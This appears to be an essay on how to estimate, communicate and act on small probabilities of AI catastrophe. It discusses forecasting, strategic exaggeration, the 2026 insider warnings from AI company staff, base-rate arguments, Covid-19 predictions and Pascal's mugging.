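This is true of total scores, but looking only at the events the second forecaster put at 1% would reveal the error much faster. If the true chance of each were one in a million, probably none of 300 such events would happen. If the 1% forecasts were calibrated, about three would be expected, and the chance of none would be only 5%. Bickel and Kim showed that the Weather Channel's 20% forecasts were miscalibrated by grouping forecasts by stated probability in this way. Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger argument when they doubt that skill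 at forecasting other events would carry over to AI.

They also suspect that forecasters' estimates tend to be too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and a high p(doom) can signal commitment among people who work on safety. The logarithmic score also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to an event that happens, so they argue that an unsure forecaster should choose the upper end of their range.

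That last argument is weaker than it looks because, as they acknowledge in a footnote, the score rewards reporting the *mean* of the range. Someone who thinks 0.1%, 1% and 10% are equally plausible should report 3.7%. That is well above the middle value, but it isn't an exaggeration, and it is the right number to multiply by the loss.

If anyone must use the estimates, Narayanan and Kapoor would choose the superforecasters', because earlier research found them more accurate than subject experts. The tournament's 2025 results weaken that argument, at least for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer governments to forecast nearer events, such as AI's effects on jobs, and adopt policies that do some good even if the risk of extinction is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase the danger.

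A reader replied beneath the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would make it worse, and that policies should also make sense if the risk is high. The objection is fair, because a government that adopted only policies worth having at negligible risk would reject every precaution that does more harm than good apart from reducing the risk, just as it would if it were certain that the risk was zero.

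Narayanan and Kapoor argue that whoever wants to restrict freedom should carry the burden of proof. Strong precautionary principles instead place it on whoever creates the risk. Neither rule measures how likely a catastrophe is.

Another reader complained that p(doom) doesn't show how much a policy would change the risk, which is also RAND's complaint about forecasts in general. Morris proposes asking how likely a disaster is under each of several policies, so that governments can compare the answers with the costs. Those answers would be no easier to verify, but they would help governments choose a policy. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration thought the response to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should be the same as to a 25% chance, because both are far too high. This is right for a precaution that is justified whenever the risk is above 0.5%. If a precaution is justified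 only above 10%, as a long and expensive pause might be, a government would still have to decide which estimate to believe.

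## Do advocates overstate the odds of AI catastrophe, and what does overstatement cost?

Advocates have an obvious reason to overstate the odds, and some probably do. But the best-known recent warnings from AI company staff look sincere, and these staff also have reasons to understate the danger. Exaggeration does the most damage once listeners expect it, because they then also discount estimates from people who aren't exaggerating.

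### The temptation to raise the number

Suppose a precaution costs 10 and halves the risk of a catastrophe. A minister counts the catastrophe as a loss of 200, so he would take the precaution only if the risk were above 10%. A campaigner counts it as a loss of 1,000 because she includes future generations, so her threshold is 2%. She believes the risk is 3%, which is enough for her but not for him. She could try to persuade him that he undervalues the loss, but that would be a long argument about ethics and she might lose it, so she is tempted to tell him the risk is 20%. Doing so would be *strategic exaggeration*, which means stating a probability higher than the one you believe in order to make others act.

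Exaggerating the risk works if the minister trusts the campaigner. But suppose he hears from 100 campaigners and knows that 20 of them believe the risk is 20% and 80 believe it is 3%. He has no other evidence and can't tell which campaigners believe which figure. If the 80 all say 20% too, his best estimate is the average of what all 100 believe, which is 6.4%. He then does nothing, even when the campaigner in front of him really believes 20%.

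A minority of exaggerators is enough to have this effect:

| Exaggerators among the 80 | Minister's estimate when he hears "20%" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 10 | 14% |
| 29 | just under 10% |
| 80 | 6.4% |

With 29 exaggerators, honest warnings stop working. An honest campaigner who notices this might say 40% to offset the minister's discount, which would give the minister a reason to discount even more. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modeled the general problem in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). When speakers can say anything without penalty and want something different from the listener, the listener can learn only roughly what they know, and learns less the further apart their interests are. In the model, the listener expects the bias and corrects for it, so the speaker gains nothing on average and information is lost.

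Real listeners don't know how many advocates exaggerate, so an advocate who does can fool a trusting audience, at least for a while. A suspicious audience will discount honest estimates even if nobody has exaggerated, so a false accusation of exaggeration can do the same damage as actual exaggeration.

### Schneider's dilemma

Climate scientists argued about overstatement long before most people had heard of AI risk. In a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine, the climatologist Stephen Schneider described a "double ethical bind". He said scientists owe people the whole truth, including the caveats, but also want to make the world better. That takes media coverage, which tempts them to offer scary scenarios and say little about their doubts. Schneider said each scientist had to decide how to balance being effective and being honest, and added, "I hope that means being both." Critics who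 quoted the passage to show that he approved of exaggeration often left out that last sentence.

He later recommended using vivid metaphors in short interviews, choosing ones that convey both the uncertainty and the urgency, and publishing longer work where people can check the details. This seems a good answer to most of the dilemma, because a campaigner can describe the stakes as dramatically as they deserve without exaggerating the probability.

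In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse and colleagues reviewed comparisons of past climate predictions with what happened, and concluded that scientists had more often underestimated the changes than overestimated them. For example, satellites showed the sea rising by about 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006, but the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's best estimate in 2001 had been under 2. If climate scientists had generally chosen effectiveness over honesty, their predictions should have been too alarming. Brysse and colleagues suggest that scientists prize restraint and therefore demand more evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a dull one.

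The review covers a limited set of predictions, and some may have been too low simply because ice sheets are hard to model. Still, it shows that people who sincerely worry about a danger don't always overstate it. Whether they do may depend on whether their colleagues reward or punish dramatic claims.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, and that he said the two companies were more focused on beating each other than on acting responsibly. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

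Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes replies from two of Coxon's former colleagues. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Samuel Marks, another team leader, said that more senior employees were generally more worried. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger also said the risk from current models is low.

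By 10 September, Coxon's post had more than 150 million views (Forlini, 2026). More senior people had said much the same before, but Jan Leike's 2024 post about resigning from OpenAI drew only 6.1 million views, as *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recalls. Lichtenberg suggests that Americans were readier to listen in 2026 because they had turned against data centres. He also suggests an *availability cascade*, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, whether or not it is true. The size of the audience is therefore little evidence of whether Coxon is right.

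Other writers soon began to misstate the details of Hubinger's estimate. His estimate covers the decade to 2036, but *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) gives it as a chance of more than 10% by 2030, which would more than double the yearly risk. *The contagion of fear* (Cantrill, 2026) attributes the figure to both Coxon and Hubinger, though it was Hubinger's.

Bryan Cantrill, who builds computers, compares warnings of AI catastrophe to a prank from his first year at university. He and some friends ran into a packed computer lab and shouted that a virus was spreading. People panicked, switched off their machines and lost their work, and some wouldn't believe the pranksters when they confessed. He concludes that experts have the public's trust and should be most careful when they raise an alarm. But the pranksters knew there was no virus, so the comparison doesn't fit advocates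 who believe their warnings.

Cantrill and the other critics mostly make different complaints. Some think the warnings are insincere. Others think that giving numbers implies knowledge nobody has, or that the warnings are good for business. Any one of these complaints could be true of a warning even if the others were not.

### Do the people warning believe it?

Most of the prominent critics accept that advocates believe their own warnings. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, treats Coxon as a good source on what people at the two companies think. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) doubts only that those people know much about the world outside their technical field. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, also thinks Coxon is sincere, but considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth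 discussing.

Coxon's resignation is some evidence of sincerity because it cost him money. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Economists call this a *costly signal*, an action that someone who didn't mean it would be unlikely to take. If he had wanted only to profit from a higher valuation of Anthropic, he would have done better to stay. But he still owns shares in OpenAI, and he could also gain from fame.

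The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman also made a drastic choice when he gave up mathematical research for AI safety immediately after receiving a Fields Medal. But Gowers explains that Tsimerman saw little future for the kind of research he enjoyed, so he may have given up less than it appears. A resignation also can't show how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is, because one person might quit over a 2% risk and another only over a 50% risk.

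People answering anonymous surveys have less reason to exaggerate for an audience. In the 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of AI researchers, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Most of these researchers didn't work on safety. Most of the questions had no deadline, so the answers don't support Hubinger's figure for the next decade, but they show that estimates of this size are common among people who aren't speaking in public.

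In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, Rob Bensinger surveyed people working on long-term AI risk. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was about 30%. Only 44 of roughly 117 people replied, and the most worried may have been the most likely to reply. But people answering in 2021 can't have invented their concern to promote a share sale in 2026. Even anonymous respondents may exaggerate strategically, though, if they expect governments to read the results.

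The main evidence against sincerity is what the companies do. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's warnings with its conduct during 2026. The usual reply is that if careful people stopped building AI, reckless people would build it instead. People can believe this sincerely even though it is convenient for anyone with a well-paid job at an AI company. The companies' conduct is better evidence of how much they will give up for safety than of what Hubinger privately believes.

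### A hunch with a percent sign

A sincere estimate can still mislead. Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that when the public hears "10%" from the head of a science team, they assume an expert has calculated it from evidence. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he objects that no such evidence exists. He wants people to keep warning and explain how things could go wrong, but leave out the number. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and says that averaging many experts' hunches just produces another hunch.

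Critics are right that Hubinger's figure of "more than 10%" is a judgement, but it isn't very precise, and he said that it was what he personally thought. Leaving out the number would hide how worried he is. Coxon wrote that AI "could" kill everyone, which would be true even if the chance were one in a million. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly in the very near term, which a reader could take to mean 1% or 40%. Someone who says "10%, and this is a guess" tells people more and is easier to disagree with.

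The stronger objection is that expertise in AI covers only part of the question. For AI to kill everyone, it would have to escape human control and then be both able and inclined to cause extinction. If someone puts the first at 40% and the second, given the first, at 30%, the chance of extinction is 12%. If the second figure were 3%, the chance would be 1.2%. Hubinger's work is relevant mainly to the first figure. The second also depends on biology, weapons and infrastructure, and Cantrill complains that Coxon mentions "extinction-level bioweapons" without explaining how AI would produce and use them. Marcus (2026), in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, argues that humans are too widespread, genetically diverse and resilient for machines to wipe out easily.

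Cantrill also invokes Carl Sagan's rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. But how extraordinary the claim is depends on the reader's prior. Someone who thinks creating something smarter than ourselves is dangerous by default would want Cantrill to supply the evidence. The lack of data doesn't favour either starting point.

Lambert gives a reason to distrust even sincere estimates from inside the companies. He describes staff, especially at Anthropic, as working with "a religious energy" and losing touch with how others see AI, though he admits that many of them forecast AI progress better than he did. Colleagues who share assumptions can make the same mistake, so the views of Hubinger, Marks and Coxon on the odds shouldn't count as three independent pieces of evidence.

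### Who benefits from the warnings?

Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) accepts that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith but still calls their warnings *criti-hype*, the historian Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. On this view, anyone who calls a product powerful enough to end humanity is also telling investors how powerful it is. The timing encouraged suspicion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation that could reach \$2 trillion, and that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible gaffe or calculated fear marketing.

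Companies may also benefit in other ways. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, argued in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025) that companies training large models had pushed governments to regulate their competitors heavily, and that some entrepreneurs had used the supposed dangers to interest investors. Marcus thinks a decade of talk about doom has mainly made the leading companies richer. He notes that investors put in billions more each time somebody warns of extinction. But they would also invest more if AI were improving, which is when people tend to warn. No published study seems to have separated the effect of the warnings from the effect of the progress.

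Hubinger's post would be poor advertising, because a company trying to profit from fear would presumably say that its product was dangerous but that it knew how to control it, and Hubinger said that his company had no plan. According to openparliament.ca, the researcher David Krueger told Canadian MPs that concerns about AI risk go back decades, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, though he acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products.

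The warnings can be true even if they help sell AI, just as fires are a real danger even though talk about them helps sell smoke alarms. The profit motive is a reason to check the evidence independently and to be wary of laws that suit the company proposing them.

Critics also say that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. Shendruk points to more than 1,600 entries in a public database of AI incidents, including scams and sexual blackmail. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), with experiments on more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about existential risk became more worried about it but no less worried about present harms. Politicians have limited time and might respond differently, so the study doesn't settle whether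 warnings about extinction displace laws on present harms.

### Reasons to say less

Coxon made the opposite accusation, writing that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. This is one person's account of private conversations, though several colleagues backed his wider claim about what staff believe.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. At a 2023 hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted this and suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, another witness, told the senators that Altman's worst fear was not employment and that Altman hadn't told them what it was. Altman then said he feared that the industry could cause significant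 harm to the world, but he did not mention extinction.

Employees can have financial reasons to keep quiet. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped this after the report. While the policy was in force, the public would have heard too little from people who had left because they were worried.

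Independent advocates may soften their views to seem respectable. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for two decades, makes this charge in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He argues that advocates who present their fears as slightly embarrassing teach listeners to be embarrassed by them too, and that officials often take the danger more seriously when someone states it plainly. His evidence is mostly his own experience, and he wants people to be as alarmed as he is. But his advice to say what one believes is sound, including for an advocate who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2%.

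The minister could correct for exaggeration if everyone exaggerated by a known amount, but he may be hearing from a campaigner who has raised her estimate and an executive who has lowered his, and he can't tell which way to adjust either number. Discounting every estimate, as critics of hype recommend, would make the executive's understatement worse.

### What happens after a warning fails?

Experiments suggest that people lose credibility when others discover they were overconfident. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues, in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), had mock jurors compare two witnesses. At first, jurors found the more confident witness more credible. When both turned out to be wrong about a detail, jurors preferred the one who had been unsure about it. An advocate who admits doubt may therefore persuade fewer people at first but keep more trust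 after a mistake.

Stating probabilities as numbers may help to preserve that trust. In *When unlikely outcomes occur* (2019), Sarah Jenkins, Adam Harris and Murray Lark gave people predictions that then seemed to fail, such as when an event described as "unlikely" happened. Communicators lost the least credibility when they had given the probability as a number. This counts against Gold's advice to warn without a number, although the experiments concerned natural hazards and a forecaster who was not promoting a cause.

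Advocacy may also do less harm to credibility than scientists fear. John Kotcher and colleagues, in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), showed each of 1,235 Americans one of several posts by an invented climate scientist. He seemed about as credible when he called for action on climate change as when he only described a finding, except that calling for more nuclear power stations made him less credible. None of the posts exaggerated, so the study doesn't show how people react to scientists who overstate their numbers.

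Outside the laboratory, people do hold failed forecasts against those who made them. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. Cantrill (2026), in *Fool's Expertise*, uses this forecast to argue that Hinton's warnings about extinction also go beyond his expertise. Cantrill remembers him predicting that radiology would cease to exist by 2021. Hinton actually said that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, but he called this "completely obvious", and people understandably remember his confidence. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, likewise cites old predictions about AI taking people's jobs as a reason to doubt the September warnings.

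Critics often mention GPT-2, a language model, as another false alarm. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Headlines called the model too dangerous to release. OpenAI published larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The delay can't fully explain that lack of evidence, because two graduate students had published their own copy in August.

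When OpenAI delayed releasing the full GPT-2 model, it did not say that serious misuse was likely. It called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". Waiting nine months had few drawbacks, so a small risk could have justified it. Much of the public nevertheless took the delay as a prediction of serious misuse, and remembered that prediction as wrong. Nobody seems to have measured whether this made people trust OpenAI less, and the company's later success suggests that any damage was limited. But a company that takes a precaution with few drawbacks would be wise to state the probability it has in mind, so that people don't assume it is high.

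Hubinger's estimate is much harder to prove wrong. Suppose a reader thinks his 10% and a sceptic's 0.1% are equally likely to be right. The chance that humanity survives the decade is 90% under Hubinger's estimate and 99.9% under the sceptic's, so if humanity does survive, the reader's confidence in Hubinger's figure should fall only from 50% to about 47%. If he had said 95%, it should fall to about 5%. Also, people can check the estimates in 2036 only if humanity has survived, so they will observe survival whichever estimate was right.

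The public may not reason this way. If nothing terrible has happened by 2031, people who heard that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade may decide that the researchers raised a false alarm. Evidence from tornado warnings is mixed on how much that would matter. Lambert expects the backlash sooner, and fears that people who want faster development will now dismiss every safety concern as a delusion, including more likely dangers such as AI-driven attacks on infrastructure. If he is right, the backlash will mostly hurt people who never mentioned extinction.

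Polls so far show no sign that the warnings have damaged the credibility of the people making them. But the polls measured worry, and people can worry about AI while distrusting those who warn about it. About two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), published eight days after Coxon's post. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. To learn how the warnings affected credibility, pollsters would have to ask the same people now and several years from now how much they trust AI researchers, and compare those who remember hearing "10%" with those who remember hearing that AI will kill everyone.

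## Does a low base rate justify ignoring a risk?

Advocates are tempted to exaggerate partly because many listeners treat an unlikely danger as no danger. Some of them argue from base rates that because nothing like this has happened before, it probably won't happen now. That is a good reason to give a catastrophe a low probability, but whether ignoring it is justified also depends on how much harm it would do and how expensive it would be to prevent.

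### What a clean record shows

Suppose people have made 100 major inventions since they took up farming, and none has wiped out humanity. Statisticians sometimes turn such a record into a probability with Laplace's *rule of succession*, which assumes at the start that every possible rate of disaster is equally plausible. After n cases without a disaster, the estimated chance of one in the next case is 1/(n + 2). With 100 inventions, that is 1/102, or just under 1%.

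Starting from a figure like this and wanting good evidence before raising it is sound reasoning. The figure may be too high, since nobody who understood the printing press would have given it a 1% chance of killing everyone. But only survivors can compile such a record, so it is less reassuring than it looks.

In the example of the Pakistani nuclear scientists, a 1% chance could justify a thorough investigation. Anyone who says "the base rate is 1%, so we can ignore it" has estimated the probability but hasn't applied the threshold rule.

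### Rounding down to zero

The crudest mistake is to treat any probability below 50% as zero. Before the 2016 US presidential election, Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 29% chance of winning. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander recalls in *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020) that most people took this to mean Trump probably wouldn't win, and were shocked when he did. They were right that he was more likely to lose, but 29% is nearly twice the chance of being shot in a round of Russian roulette.

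Alexander thinks the same mistake explains an odd result from a survey he ran for an online forum about probabilistic reasoning. Many frequent users had paid to have their brains frozen after death, in case a future civilisation could revive them. These users put the chance of success at 12%, while a control group with no interest in the procedure put it at 15%. On his reading, the control group decided not to sign up because 15% meant it probably wouldn't work, while the users thought a 12% chance of eternal life was a bargain. He admits that both numbers may be much too high. The control group may also have wanted eternal life less, in which case they reasonably required a higher chance of success before signing up and made no mistake.

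People make a related error when they hear that there is "no evidence" of a danger. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Alexander complains that doctors cited a lack of evidence to dismiss the idea that the new coronavirus could spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

How reassuring a lack of evidence should be depends on how hard people have looked. Suppose a doctor's credence that a virus spreads between people is 30%, and a study would detect the spread 80% of the time if it were happening and never report it otherwise. If the study finds nothing, the doctor's credence should fall to:

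(0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70) = 0.06 / 0.76, or about 8%

If nobody has done the study, the estimate should stay at 30%. A base rate can help when there is no direct evidence. For example, Alexander doubts that an untested drug cures cancer, because most substances don't. This reasoning works because there are many comparable substances, but it is much harder to say what is comparable to an AI that surpasses humans.

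### From "nobody knows" to "probably fine"

The economist Tyler Cowen argued for going ahead with AI in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023). Nobody who saw the first printing presses knew what they would lead to, he writes, and nobody can predict the longer-term effects of AI either. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is pretty unlikely. He therefore thinks extinction is one distant possibility among many and shouldn't impress us very much.

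Alexander replied that this was an example of the *safe uncertainty fallacy*, the reasoning that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He then looked for a stronger argument that Cowen might have had in mind.

Cowen might be relying on the low base rate of things that kill all of humanity. Alexander answers that he could choose a different base rate. By his count, a more intelligent species has replaced a less intelligent one about a dozen times in human evolution and wiped it out each time, which gives a base rate of about 100%. The history is doubtful, but Alexander uses it only to show that the base rate depends on the comparison chosen. He calls trading such comparisons "reference class tennis". Anyone who bases an estimate on past inventions has to explain why AI is more like a printing press than like a more intelligent species.

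Cowen might also mean that extinction is one of 100 or so possible outcomes, which would make its chance about 1%. This assumes that the outcomes are equally likely, which listing them doesn't show. Alexander imagines a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. The aliens may want to study us, buy uranium, convert us to their religion or kill us. An optimist could make the deadly plan look as unlikely as they liked by thinking of more harmless ones.

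Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty has the same problem. He says that a statement we know nothing about, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should get a probability of 50%. If we knew nothing about AI, we could split the probability equally between extinction and survival, which gives extinction 50%, or among extinction, decline, prosperity and little change, which gives it 25%. His estimate that AI has a 33% chance of causing extinction doesn't depend on this rule. He is also right to ask Cowen what number "distant possibility" stands for.

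The best defence of Cowen is that he was arguing mainly about what to do, and Alexander leaves out much of that argument. Cowen thinks the stability of recent decades is ending anyway, so a pause wouldn't preserve it. He expects AI to help with other existential risks, worries that China will take the lead if America waits, and sees no prospect of international cooperation. He also supports alignment work and has funded some. According to EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he believes people who fear AI are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state.

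In terms of the threshold rule, Cowen's view is that a pause would cost a lot and remove little of the risk. In an earlier example, a measure that cost 10 and halved the risk of losing 200 had a threshold of 10%. If a pause at the same cost removed only a tenth of the risk, because other countries kept developing AI, its threshold would be 50%. Someone could therefore accept Alexander's 33% and still oppose the pause. Cowen also argues, fairly, that destruction is easier to describe than the many ways a society might adapt, so people who argue about AI for long enough may talk themselves into pessimism.

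But this defence itself relies on predictions. Cowen expects AI to do considerably more good than harm, and he expects a pause to achieve little. If nobody can foresee what AI will do, it is hard to see how he can know either. *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* adds that uncertainty about a technology's long-term effects doesn't answer technical arguments about its immediate effects. An engineer can warn that a particular reactor design might melt down without knowing how nuclear power will change the world.

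### Two ways of being conservative

*Conservative prediction* means demanding strong evidence before believing something surprising, whereas *conservative decision-making* means demanding strong evidence of safety before exposing people to harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrated the difference with a toll bridge in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). A conservative revenue forecaster assumes that half as many drivers as expected will use the bridge, while a conservative engineer assumes ten times as many, most of them in heavy lorries.

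Scientists have good reasons to predict conservatively. A false result can mislead other researchers for years, while waiting for another experiment usually only delays a true one. Weighing errors this way makes sense when publishing papers, but it may be a bad way to decide whether to protect people.

Doctors have seen many plausible treatments fail in randomised trials, so they don't believe a new drug works until trials show it. This habit protects patients from untested drugs, but when the unproven treatment is a cheap precaution, waiting for trials leaves people exposed to harm. Smith and Pell made this point as a joke in the *British Medical Journal* in 2003, when they complained that no randomised trial had shown parachutes to be effective.

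Alexander thinks this habit explains why the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised against face masks early in the Covid-19 pandemic. He had suspected officials of lying to save masks for health workers, but found that the agency had been giving the same advice for years. He put the chance that masks worked at perhaps 80%, far higher than it needs to be to justify such an easy precaution.

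AI researchers can look complacent for similar reasons. Many respondents to Grace's 2023 survey saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, but most respondents didn't work on safety. To a conservative decision-maker, they look like engineers who open a bridge while many of them think it has a 10% chance of collapsing. The researchers may think they have nothing to act on yet because they see only an abstract argument that no experiment has confirmed. Some may have given a number only to answer the question, without believing it or treating extinction as a real possibility in their work. Explaining expected loss to them would then achieve little, and a laboratory demonstration of dangerous behaviour might achieve more.

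### February 2020

By 27 January 2020, the World Health Organization had reported 2,798 cases of the new coronavirus. Good Judgment Open (2020), a public forecasting site, asked how many there would be by 20 March. On 20 February, superforecasters put the chance of more than 200,000 cases at 3%. Winton Centre's *It's the ignorance, stupid* reports that they saw no reason to change this estimate two weeks later. By 13 March, after the count had reached 125,288, they had raised their estimate to 13%, according to Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020). The count passed 200,000 within a week.

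Specialists also struggled to predict the spread of COVID-19. In UnHerd in April 2020, the journalist Tom Chivers described a University of Massachusetts project that asked 18 virologists, epidemiologists and other experts in mid-March how many confirmed cases the United States would have by 29 March. Their average guess was 20,000, but the actual number was 122,653. Only three experts had a worst-case estimate that high. Penn Today's *Superforecasters are making eerily accurate predictions about COVID-19* reports that Philip Tetlock, who pioneered research on superforecasters, thought the experts had been better at warning of the basic danger than at tracking its course.

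None of these figures is an estimate of the chance of a pandemic. Someone sure that a pandemic was coming could still have expected confirmed cases not to reach 200,000 until May. The 3% shows that forecasters underestimated how fast the count would rise, but they might have given a much higher probability to a pandemic occurring that year.

In *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*, Alexander argues that the pandemic was too hard to predict in mid-February to blame anyone for missing it. Even the stock market reached a record high that month. He blames people for how they acted under uncertainty. Journalists reported that the virus probably wouldn't be a disaster, but he doubts the experts they relied on could have put the chance of one below 10% when Wuhan was already under lockdown. He says a 10% chance of a devastating pandemic should have been the headline.

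He praises the journalist Kelsey Piper, whose advice was right even though her prediction was wrong. She wrote on 6 February that the virus probably wouldn't become a nightmare pandemic but still might, and later urged readers to stock up on essentials.

Evidence about the British government partly supports Alexander. The chair's statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* says that all four governments in the UK knew the virus might infect up to 80% of the population in a reasonable worst case, with a very significant loss of life. Yet it calls February 2020 "a lost month". But a worst case describes the size of a loss and doesn't give its probability, and the inquiry also found that the governments had failed to appreciate the level of risk. Pym reports in *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment* that scientific advisers didn't recommend a change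 of policy by 12 March because they didn't know how widely the virus was spreading. Alexander's claim that the failure lay in acting is therefore too simple, because it also lay partly in judging the danger.

Whether a small chance justifies acting also depends on the measure. Suppose a pandemic would cost a country 1,000 units. If buying masks and tests early costs 2 units and prevents a tenth of the damage, it is worthwhile when the probability of a pandemic is above 2%. If closing schools and businesses for months costs 100 units and prevents half the damage, the probability must be above 20%. Alexander thinks a 10% or 20% chance would have been enough to justify quarantine and social distancing. That is convincing for a few weeks of cancelled events, but less convincing for months of closures.

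Chivers suggests that officials and journalists keep quiet about a 10% chance because, if they are right about the odds, nothing will happen nine times out of ten and people will accuse them of crying wolf. He also admits that he may be picking out people who warned about Covid-19 only because their warnings turned out to be right. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, whom Alexander also praises, had warned about Ebola in 2014 and quoted a CDC projection of a million cases, but there were only about 30,000. Alexander doesn't count this against her, because she had said only that the outbreak might be terrible, and such warnings may have helped to contain it. That is fair, but to judge how well she chooses her warnings, we would also need to know how many outbreaks she didn't warn about.

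### When is a probability too small to act on?

If a small chance of a large loss can justify action, someone might be able to justify any action by describing a large enough loss. Yudkowsky described this problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill a colossal number of people if he doesn't get it. He can write the number in a few symbols, but writing it out in full would take more material than the known universe contains. However little his victim believes him, he can name a number so large that the expected loss outweighs the five dollars. Yudkowsky wouldn't pay, but he couldn't say exactly why, and he worried that an AI built to calculate expected values would pay.

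The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the problem into a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging* (2009). An unarmed mugger offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return for his wallet, which Pascal values at one happy day. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger can and will keep his promise. The offer therefore has an expected value of 100 happy days, which is more than the wallet is worth to him, so he hands it over.

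One answer is that a promise should become less believable as it gets bigger. Bostrom's Pascal accepts this while the mugger is still offering money, since he thinks the man is much less likely to bring him 20,000 livres than 100. But to block the mugging, the probability he assigns to the promise would have to fall at least as fast as the promise grows, and it isn't clear why it always should.

Bradley Monton proposes a simpler answer in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019): treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. In the Oxford doctoral thesis *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), Kosonen traces the idea to the eighteenth-century mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli and compares several proposed cut-offs. The Comte de Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, a risk he thought reasonable people ignored. The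 Marquis de Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. Monton's cut-off is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance that a fair coin lands on tails 50 or 51 times in a row.

Any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but Kosonen describes worse problems. One is that whether a probability falls below the cut-off depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. A 10% chance of extinction over a century is well above Buffon's cut-off. If we spread it evenly over every hour of the century, each hour's chance is about 1 in 9 million, so the cut-off would let us ignore the risk in every hour.

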